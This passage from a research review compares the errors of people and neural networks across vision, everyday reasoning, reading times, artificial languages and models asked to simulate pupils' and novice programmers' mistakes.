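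The networks agreed with one another much more than people did. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an agreement score of 0.711 on the same images, despite their different designs. More accurate networks matched people better on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the images with conflicting cues. The networks had thus learned largely the same errors from human labels, and most of these were errors that people did not make.

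Newer models come closer to human behavior. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) give figures for a benchmark of distorted and artificial images. Shape bias is the share of choices that follow shape, out of those that follow either shape or texture.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
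| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Imagen relies on shape even more than people do but still makes different errors from them, so a preference for shape is not enough to produce the human pattern of errors. Some of the researchers who adapted Imagen, an image generator, for classification had suggested that learning to generate images made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and so removes fine detail. Shrinking pictures in the same way raised OpenCLIP's score from 0.28 to 0.35, and blurring them raised it to 0.37 without further training.

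The researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on these images, which could have inflated the score. But a filter based on older measurements of how much detail people can see at a glance gave almost the same score, 0.365. Much of the mismatch therefore came from giving the classifiers detail that people could not see, which let them avoid some human errors. Chess models without the clock had the opposite problem. They missed the errors of hurried players because they lacked information that affected the players.

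Models are now more accurate than people on some difficult images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on pictures with six unusual distortions, such as breaking the image into bent vertical lines or covering parts of it with stickers. The best models generally matched or beat the best people, although people did better than every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models. The researchers conclude that better performance now indicates less human-like vision. Some of the low scores may reflect the difference in accuracy, because a model that makes few errors can have only a few in common with people.

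Vision-language models also share the human emphasis on shape when learning new words. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave models and people made-up names for unfamiliar objects, then altered the objects. Both judged the old name less acceptable when the shape had changed than when the texture had, though the models applied the names more broadly than people did.

### Everyday reasoning

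Language models seem to match people's errors more closely. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove. The 433 problems fell into 11 categories, each about either the outcome of an event or its cause.

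People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model that matched them best, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly this model favoured the right answer. For example, both did worse when Ali was south of a painting and turned around than when Ali was south of a city, although turning around changes neither direction.

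A correlation between category averages is a much weaker result than a match on individual items, and the match was weaker on individual items. In a second set of problems, the researchers changed only an irrelevant object. When the object on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. The correlation between people and gemma-4-12b on these problems was 0.40.

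Carelessness does not explain the human errors. The researchers tested a second group and later repeated questions that participants had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time multiplied the odds of a wrong answer the second time by about 3.8, and participants often wrote justifications for their mistakes. The researchers also checked whether some of the original participants had used chatbots, and found no separate group whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's.

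DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were the most accurate models, at 90% and 87%, but their results predicted human accuracy less well than gemma-4-12b's did. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few errors to compare. R1 still wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and for another model's answers. So some of the problems that were hard for people were also hard for R1, even though it did not make the same mistakes.

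### Changing the model's internal activity

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the parts of the models that produce the human-like answers. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. (They sometimes call these heads "neurons".)

They wrote three versions of each problem that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, such as "south" instead of "north", and three that changed only irrelevant content, such as a mountain instead of a painting. They then ran the original problem through the model while replacing one head's activity with its activity from one of the altered versions. They classed the head as sensitive to abstract structure if the answer shifted more when the activity came from a version with a new relation, and as sensitive to content if it shifted more when the activity came from a version with new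 content.

Next they switched off the heads of each type, a few at a time. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced the similarity less than switching off heads at random. The same pattern appeared across the 15 models whose answers were closest to people's.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the human-like pattern depends on parts of the models that respond to irrelevant details. However, removing those parts also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing other parts did, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. The researchers conclude that people and models both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns, but they could test this directly only in the models. Their conclusion about people is based on behaviour.

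### Predicted fallacies

A theory of human reasoning can also predict which wrong answer people will give. In the erotetic theory, the philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues propose that people treat a statement with several alternatives as a question and the next statement as its answer.

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is true. But about 60% of people say that it does follow. According to the theory, they take Sally's king as the answer to "Which of the two is it?" and drop the second alternative too early.

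*Humans in Humans Out* (2023) applied the theory to OpenAI's GPT models. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, extended the test to 38 models from many companies. They used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and set them in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying strange substances. The models had to say what followed, if anything.

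The researchers compared the results with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Higher-rated models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies. The correlation between rating and this share was a modest 0.36, and a similar trend appeared when they ranked models by estimated training computation.

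Reversing the order of the statements prevented many of the fallacies, as it often does in people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then correctly answered half of the problems on which it had committed a fallacy. Order doesn't affect what follows logically, so this supports the idea that the models were filtering alternatives in something like the way the theory describes. But the researchers did not give the 383 problems to people, so the comparison relies on the theory predicting human errors accurately.

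This is consistent with the finding that the best models match people less well on everyday problems, because the two studies measure different things. A weak model might get 40 of 100 problems wrong, ten of them through predicted fallacies, while a strong model gets ten wrong, five of them through predicted fallacies. The share of errors that are predicted fallacies is 25% for the weak model and 50% for the strong one, but the strong model makes half as many human-like errors. It would therefore look more human by Richardson and colleagues' measure and less human by Studdiford and Lupyan's.

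That arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because the higher-rated models in the fallacy study did not make fewer errors, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with how often they committed the fallacies. Their mix of errors did change. Better models may make fewer muddled mistakes, leaving mostly those that the problem itself makes tempting. The studies also used different problems and largely different models, and the reasoning models in the fallacy study were limited to 2,400 thinking tokens. If people and current models answered the same 383 problems, researchers could calculate both measures from one set of results.

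### Surprise and reading times

Reading times let researchers compare people and models even where nobody makes an error, because people slow down at words they do not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it and equals the model's loss on that word. They record how long people look at each word of a text and check how well surprisal predicts those times.

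Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, examined 13 models from two families and found that, within each family, models that predicted text better were worse at predicting reading times. Surprisal from the larger models underpredicted the time readers spent on names and overpredicted the time they spent on function words, such as conjunctions. Rare words cause much of the problem, according to *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024), because models learn to predict them late in training and large models eventually predict them far better than readers can.

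Making a language model's predictions less certain brings them closer to people's. In *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023), adjusting the temperature, which controls this certainty, improved a standard measure of fit to reading times by up to 89%. Larger models fit worse than smaller ones, but poor calibration does not explain this, because the larger models' confidence generally matched their accuracy better.

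Oh and Linzen blame the models' vast training data as well as memory. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times mostly follow very simple statistics. Using eye-tracking records from 470 people, they found that reading times correlated best with how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Statistics for sequences of three, four and five words correlated progressively less well.

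The same account explains why training eventually makes the match worse. Language models learn these short-range statistics early and more complicated ones later. In the Pythia family of models, the fit to reading times peaked after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, around the point where the models' predictions most resembled statistics for two- and three-word sequences.

Michaelov and Levy suggest that readers don't have time to do anything more elaborate. People usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so the brain has to plan the next eye movement before it has fully worked out the sentence so far. They acknowledge that longer-range context also affects reading, and it may matter more in sentences that psychologists design to be difficult.

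However, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar decline for brain scans, which do not depend on when the eye moves, so eye movements may not fully explain the decline. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, raises the possibility that the effect of model size also varies with the kind of text.

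### Shared principles or copying

A human-like error in a model trained on human text may come from a bias the model shares with people, or it may be copied from the text. The researcher Jake Russin describes this problem in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, a Brown Daily Herald article about an experiment in which people and models learned a made-up adjective from feedback on which shapes it described. Language models behaved more like people than other kinds of computational model did, whether their answers were right or wrong. Russin, who was not involved in the experiment, points out that training a model to predict human language gives it an incentive to mimic human thinking.

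Some of these comparisons leave less room for copying than others. Ordinary text does not record how long its readers looked at each word, so a model can predict reading times only because it and the readers have learned some of the same regularities in the language. Similarly, an image classifier's labels are meant to name what is in a photograph, not what people mistake it for after a brief glimpse.

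Copying is a more serious possibility for reasoning errors. The models probably hadn't memorised the answers, since the scenarios were new and the settings invented, but they may have been trained on many arguments with the same flaws. Richardson and colleagues list training on faulty human reasoning as a possible explanation for their result.

A model could also learn these errors from text without mistakes. Most true sentences about a stew and a lit stove probably describe the stew getting hotter. A learner that relies on this association will answer that the stew on the table gets warmer, as nearly everyone in the experiment did. That would be a shared-bias error, and the model would presumably have content-sensitive heads like those Studdiford and Lupyan found. But a model that had copied the error from careless writers could have the same heads, so switching them off would not show whether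 they came from such text or from error-free text.

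## Teaching people and networks the same material

Researchers can rule out copied errors by giving people and networks the same task and training the networks only on the correct answers. If both then make the same mistake, it must come from the task or from something common to how they learn. Language experiments cannot fully rule out copying, because language models learn from text that people wrote, but researchers can still test the models on words and phrases that don't appear in that text.

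### Rules and exceptions

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs came in eight kinds, with two types each of wings, antennae and body pattern. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two were exceptions. Each person judged 240 bugs and found out the right answer after each guess. The researchers then trained a small neural network for each person on the same bugs in the same order, using the right answers and not the person's guesses.

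People and networks both tended to learn the rule first and apply it to the exceptions. When exceptions made up a quarter of the bugs throughout, people got only 44% of them right in the first 48 trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell below chance. This is a shared-bias error, since all the feedback was correct. The task alone does not make the error inevitable, because a learner that memorised each of the eight bugs separately would not do worse than chance on any of them.

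Other groups saw the same number of exceptions in a different order. For one group, the share of bugs that were exceptions rose from none to half, and for another it fell from half to none. The table shows which strategy best described the answers in a final test.

| Exceptions in training | People, rule only | Networks, rule only | People, rule and exceptions | Networks, rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
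| Constant share | 30% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Rising share | 22% | 19% | 65% | 51% |
| Falling share | 57% | 58% | 19% | 29% |

Both people and networks did better on the exceptions with a rising share and worse with a falling share. The networks' loss from the falling share disappeared when the researchers added a final block with the usual mix of bugs, so the loss was mostly forgetting. The gain from the rising share shrank but remained.

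The networks match people closely partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to reproduce average human accuracy. Still, a rising share of exceptions helped the networks in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise they tried. The strategies of people and networks differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points when both had the same order of training, and by 12.0 when the researchers reassigned the networks to orders at random. Much of the resemblance therefore did not depend on the order.

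A second experiment is better evidence, because the researchers kept the networks' settings and refitted only the rate of random answers. Before the main task, 1,027 people learned to sort a different set of bugs. Some could sort them by a single feature, while others had to combine two. Rubruck and colleagues expected the one-feature group to gain more from a rising share of exceptions, because these people had just learned to ignore features they would need in the main task. The rising share increased the proportion of people who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 42% to 79% in the one-feature group and from 51% to 73% in the other.

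The networks showed the same pattern. A rising share improved their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature training and by 1.8 points after two-feature training. One-feature training had reduced the networks' internal representation of the bugs to little more than a single dimension. When the researchers kept the hidden layer fixed, the earlier task no longer affected the size of the benefit.

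One difference remained. In the first experiment, a rising share of exceptions made people better at the ordinary bugs too, but made the networks slightly worse at them. That loss also disappeared when training ended with a mixed block, so the networks seem to forget the rule more easily than people do.

### Learning the common answers first

Learners can also pick up how common each answer is before they learn when it applies. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, had people spend three days learning which plants went with which planets. Some plants went with many planets and others with few.

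Suppose one plant goes with four of eight planets and another with only one. A learner that ignores the planet and minimises its average squared error will give the first plant a value of 0.5 and the second 0.125. Networks passed through a stage much like this before they learned to tell the planets apart. Early in training, people also chose the most widely shared plants too often, including for planets where they did not belong. A second group of participants made the same error.

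The mathematics of simple linear networks explains why this stage comes first. The time a network needs to learn a regularity in the data is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is the regularity's strength. The average answer is the strongest regularity in this task, provided the network has "bias terms", which are adjustable constants that it adds regardless of the input. Linear networks without these constants skipped the stage, so the task does not make this error inevitable either.

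Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, went through the stage even without bias terms when the images resembled one another, but not when the researchers put each type of image in a separate region of a larger picture. The same early error can therefore come from a network's design or from its input, and the researchers could not tell from the experiment which, if either, causes it in people.

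### Squares and irregular shapes

Some human tendencies do not appear in ordinary networks. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes. Five were the same apart from size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the odd one out more easily when the other shapes were regular, such as squares or rectangles. Regularity made no difference to the baboons, and a standard vision network made errors more like the baboons' than the people's.

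Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity*, tried to give networks the human tendency with two techniques. One was a "relational bottleneck", which lets a network use only comparisons between shapes, not the details of any single shape. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, calculates how similar each pair of lists is, and chooses the odd one out from the resulting six-by-six table.

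The other ingredient was geometric pretraining, which taught the network to represent two shapes as similar if they shared properties such as parallel lines, right angles, equal sides and equal angles. A comparison network instead had standard pretraining, which taught it to treat rotated and resized copies of one picture as similar and different pictures as dissimilar.

With standard pretraining, the network's error rates across the 11 types of shape correlated at 0.70 with the monkeys' and 0.005 with people's. With geometric pretraining, the correlation with people's was 0.72. Both networks had the relational bottleneck, so the difference came from the pretraining. The bottleneck did matter in a separate memory task, where a network with it came close to human accuracy on new shapes and one without it did much worse.

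The researchers gave the networks no human answers, but they did supply the regularities that people notice, because the geometric properties came from a model that Sablé-Meyer and colleagues had built to explain how people perceive shapes. The result shows that a network can have this human bias, but not that it would acquire the bias from ordinary training. In the bug experiment, by contrast, nobody had to teach the networks to neglect exceptions.

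### Endings for invented words

Models and people can generalise by the same broad method and still disagree about particular cases. English turns some adjectives into nouns with *-ity* (*available*, *availability*) and others with *-ness* (*selfish*, *selfishness*). For *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues invented 200 adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*. They confirmed that neither the adjectives nor their noun forms occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. They then compared GPT-J's choice of ending with the choices of 22 English speakers.

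The choice of suffix is easy for *friquish*, because adjectives in *-ish* almost always take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. The researchers fitted two kinds of cognitive model for these adjectives to GPT-J's training text, one that infers rules and one that compares a new word with stored examples. The best example-based model matched GPT-J on 69% of *-ive* words and 70% of *-ous* words, while the best rule-based model matched it on 66% of each. Only the difference for *-ous* was statistically significant.

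Real words gave better evidence against rules. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were common in its training text, even for the most regular endings. If it were applying one rule to every word ending in *-ish*, its confidence would not depend on how common the word was.

According to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, people also rely on analogy, but they draw on a mental dictionary in which each word has a single entry. GPT-J instead gives weight to every occurrence of a word, which is unsurprising because the training loss counts each one. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, counting each similar word once favours *-ity*, since 88 nouns formed from *-lative* adjectives end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* 26 times, and GPT-J prefers *pepulativeness*.

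The table shows how often each model chose the ending that most of the speakers chose.

| Ending | Examples, each word counted once | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *-ive* | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| *-ous* | 64% | 50% | 40% |

The simple model that counts each word once did best. Although GPT-4 is much more capable than GPT-J, it agreed with speakers less often, and less often than chance. The test used only 50 invented words for each ending, and both language models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

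Speakers also find some rare words familiar because they recognise their parts, as with *precancellation*. But Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J gave rare words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words.

### Languages that people do not speak

Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, hold that people have innate biases that make some imaginable languages impossible for them to learn. If a network learned these "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, it would presumably lack those biases. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that GPT-2, a small early language model, learned English more efficiently than it learned versions of English with altered word order or grammar.

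Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended that test to nine languages in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, and the result did not hold up well. They altered each language in six ways and trained a separate GPT-2 from scratch on every version. The model learned the natural language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. It learned the natural version more easily in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed whole sentences. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini's group and used different training settings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

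Reversing a sentence leaves its total information unchanged, so the lowest possible loss is the same in both directions. The same is true of a fixed shuffle, which rearranges all sentences of a given length in the same way. If a model does worse on a reversed or fixed-shuffle language, the cause is its own bias or too little training. A random shuffle adds up to log₂(n!) bits to a sentence of *n* words, or 6.9 bits for five words, and no learner can predict them. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a related objection, that the languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or random. This is clearly right about random shuffles, but it does not explain difficulty with a fixed one.

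In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely ones. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity compared with a matching version of ordinary English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B |
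|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58.3% | +36.6% |
| Verb marker moved four words later | +32.9% | +13.2% |
| Full reversal | +1.1% | −0.5% |

In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the increase was 17.0% for the fixed shuffle and 1.2% for the moved marker. The larger models had trouble mainly with the random shuffle, as the theory predicts. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar. But Llama and Qwen had trained on at least 9 trillion tokens before they saw the altered languages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of earlier training.

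GPT-2 does seem to share one bias with people, a preference for nearby information. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) created artificial languages in which the last few symbols didn't help predict the next one, but earlier symbols did. GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on all of them, but it took longer when the useful symbols were further back. A model that fills in gaps, instead of always predicting the next symbol, learned these languages as easily as their counterparts with nearby clues. The preference may therefore come from predicting symbols in order, which people also have to do when they listen.

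Other comparisons also have mixed results. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) found that irregular word order consistently made a language harder for models to learn, while reversing the word order had little effect. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, trained models on 96 constructed languages. The models' preferences matched the world's languages in the basic order of clauses, but the models also learned combinations of grammatical features that are rare or unknown in real languages.

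These tests have no direct human comparison because, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out, raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Researchers mostly rely on a pattern's absence from all known languages to infer that people cannot learn it, but other pressures also shape languages. Iterated learning can also magnify a weak bias, so a small difference in how easily a network learns two languages could still matter over many generations.

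### A word order missing from the training text

Models sometimes acquire a human preference without direct examples. English speakers say "these two fluffy dogs", with the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then "these". Languages that put such words after the noun often reverse this order, which keeps each word's relative distance from the noun the same. In one survey of 576 languages, about 82% fit this pattern. In experiments with invented languages, people who have learned only phrases with one modifier, such as "these dogs" and "two dogs", tend to follow the pattern when they combine modifiers, even if their own language goes against it.

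Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a similar problem. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and split every phrase that combined these types of modifier, so that "these two dogs" became separate examples with "these dogs" and "two dogs". They trained models of three sizes from scratch and compared the probabilities the models gave to phrases such as "these two dogs" and "two these dogs". The models preferred the human order in 70% to 76% of cases, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

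The models chose the usual order most consistently when "this" or "these" came with a number, up to 94% of the time, and least consistently when it came with an adjective. People, by contrast, typically show the strongest preference when it comes with an adjective.

One proposed explanation for the human preference is that adjectives have closer ties to particular nouns than numbers do, so learners put them closer to the noun. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured these ties in the training text, but the ties predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned the order from phrases such as "the two dogs". The researchers did not count "the" as a modifier, so these phrases could stay in the training text, and a model that learned to use "these" much like "the" could apply the same order. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026)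 describes a way to test such ideas. The method ranks training sentences by their influence on a model's grammatical preferences, sets aside the direct examples, and retrains the model without the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

The experiment therefore shows that a general learner can acquire this preference without innate grammatical rules. But the preference may not come from the learner alone, because people who share it had shaped the English in the rest of the text.

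### Adding human biases on purpose

Researchers can also change a network's inductive bias deliberately, as Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did for language in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. They drew many small artificial languages from the prior of a Bayesian model, which favours certain kinds of linguistic pattern. They then trained a network to learn each language from a few examples, adjusting its starting weights so that later learning would be faster. This process, which they call distillation, puts the prior into the starting weights.

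The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from little data, much as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn parts of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which are too complex for most Bayesian models. Someone must first write down a suitable prior for the method to work, and a prior over formal patterns covers only some of what a child might bring to learning language. Campbell and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their memory task, where the training shapes came from a Bayesian model with a rich prior over geometric patterns.

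A cruder approach is to train a model on artificial structures before any natural language. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this seemed to give models a bias related to the direction of reading. However, natural language was easier than the altered versions for all the models compared, whatever their preliminary training.

For vision, Google DeepMind used human judgements instead of a formal prior. In a typical test, people pick the odd one out of three images, which shows that they consider the other two more alike. A model's odd-one-out accuracy is how often it makes the same choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger networks classified photographs better but did not consistently have higher odd-one-out accuracy. A simple transformation of the networks' internal representations, fitted to human choices,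 improved this accuracy even on new images.

The DeepMind study, published in *Nature* in 2025, extended this idea. The researchers adjusted a teacher model to fit human choices, used it to judge many more sets of images, and trained other vision models on its judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, reports the largest gains on broad differences between kinds of object. After the extra training, the models agreed with people on 65.7% to 68.6% of these choices. The weakest had started at about 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. On finer distinctions, the models reached only 59% to 63%. They also did better than before on several other vision tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of image.

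On the broad differences, the models' agreement with people was higher than the human reliability score of 61.9%. A model can exceed this score without being more human than people if it always gives the popular answer. If 70% of people choose one image and 30% another, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, while a model that always chooses the popular image agrees with 70% of people. A model that matches people's similarity judgements also may not match their error consistency, since two observers can group objects in the same way and still misidentify different pictures. Most of the training judgements came from the teacher model, so its mistakes about people could pass to the other models.

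Adding a human bias in these ways requires a prior, a list of properties or a collection of people's judgements. Networks neglected exceptions and overused common answers without any of these. Anchoring probably does require human input or experience. If a network were trained from scratch on correct estimates, each paired with a random number from a wheel, the number would not help it predict the estimates, and with more examples it should learn to ignore the number.

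## Asking capable models to make human mistakes

A model that avoids a human mistake by default may still be able to make it on request. Language models are first trained on text that includes many descriptions of the errors schoolchildren and other beginners make, but developers then train them to answer correctly. Asking a model to answer like a ten-year-old therefore tests how well it can act, like Yudkowsky's actor who plays an error-prone person.

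### Simulated pupils

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. The researchers gave six language models the same texts and questions, told them to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and reminded them that the student might get some answers wrong. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one real pupil. For comparison, the researchers also scored random guesses and a held-out group of pupils from other classes.

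| Who answered | Correct answers | Divergence from pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The real pupils got 68.7% right. More capable models fitted them worse, and all six models fitted them worse than guessing did.

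The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions of total scores, P for the real pupils and Q for the others. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In bits, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose 30% of pupils get low scores, 50% middling scores and 20% high scores. If every simulated pupil gets a high score, the result is 0.61. If 90% of guessers get low scores and 10% get middling ones, the result is 0.32, because their scores overlap more with the pupils'.

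The divergence does not depend on which questions anyone got wrong, so guessers can have a fairly human distribution of scores without making human errors. To compare individual questions, Balog and Bakken correlated each question's success rate among real pupils with its success rate in the other groups. The correlation was 0.90 for held-out pupils, 0.41 for guessing and between 0.24 and 0.33 for the models. Guessing probably did this well because a guesser gets half the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest.

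The researchers then randomly changed correct answers from two models to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. The divergence fell to about 0.1, so most of the original mismatch came from the models getting too many questions right. However, the rank correlation between the questions' success rates fell below 0.1, because the added errors were unrelated to difficulty.

Asking models to answer like weaker pupils did not work reliably. When the prompt described a below-average reader who gets about two-thirds of the answers right, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed this description fairly well, but Llama 3.3 hardly changed. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that telling models to act as students of different abilities typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

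Limiting what the models could remember worked better. Balog and Bakken had each model read the text, write down at most four facts, and answer without seeing the text again. The divergence fell to between 0.09 and 0.19 across the six models. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important. As with the blurred photographs for image classifiers, removing information made the results more human. But the question-by-question correlations were still below 0.4, so the models mostly failed on different questions from the pupils.

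### Simulated programmers

Models make errors when prompted to, and the errors can look convincing. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for programs that ran but contained exactly one logical error that a student might make. Two annotators then judged 205 real student programs and 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which were which.

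Annotators took 83.7% of Claude's programs for human work. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they recognised real student programs as human, since annotators who called everything human would score 100%. They also rated Claude's errors more plausible than the students', at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale.

| Main error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
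| Boundary, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood problem or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Endless loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Claude mostly made clean, textbook mistakes, and Keramati and colleagues call it an "idealized novice". The instruction to include exactly one error must explain part of the difference from students' mistakes, because it ruled out the programs with several tangled faults that students often write. The models' programs also resembled real ones less on problems that students had found harder, but the measure counts edits, so longer programs may explain part of this result.

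### Holding on to a misconception

A pupil who calculates 82 − 25 as 63 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Hearing that the answer is wrong does not tell the pupil why. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a wrong answer of this kind and asked them to play the student who had given it. A simulated teacher then addressed the real misconception, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the correct answer in each case and calculated

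selective flip score = F_T − ½ (F_M + F_G)

where F_T is the rate after feedback on the real misconception, F_M after feedback on the wrong one, and F_G after general feedback. A student who changes only when the feedback is relevant scores 1, and one who changes equally often whatever the feedback scores 0.

On arithmetic problems, gpt-oss-120b corrected itself 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, for a score of about 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself 73%, 68% and 59% of the time, for a score of about 0.09. Asking models to consider whether the feedback was relevant raised the highest score only to 0.14. Models that were better at solving the problems were less selective, because almost any hint of an error led them to work out the right answer.

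The prompt gave the models the wrong answer, and they had to infer the misconception behind it. Several could do this. When Do and colleagues had them explain the wrong answer first, the stronger models described the misconception coherently but dropped it after any feedback. A realistic score may be well below 1, because real pupils sometimes find their own mistake after hearing only that they have made one. The study did not test real pupils.

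A model playing a pupil can show knowledge the pupil should lack, even when it has a detailed description of the pupil's beliefs. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each with a written profile of its knowledge and misconceptions. They selected moments when GPT-5.3 had shown too much knowledge and asked several models the same questions. On subtraction, GPT-5.3 contradicted its profile again in 61.7% of cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the conversation.

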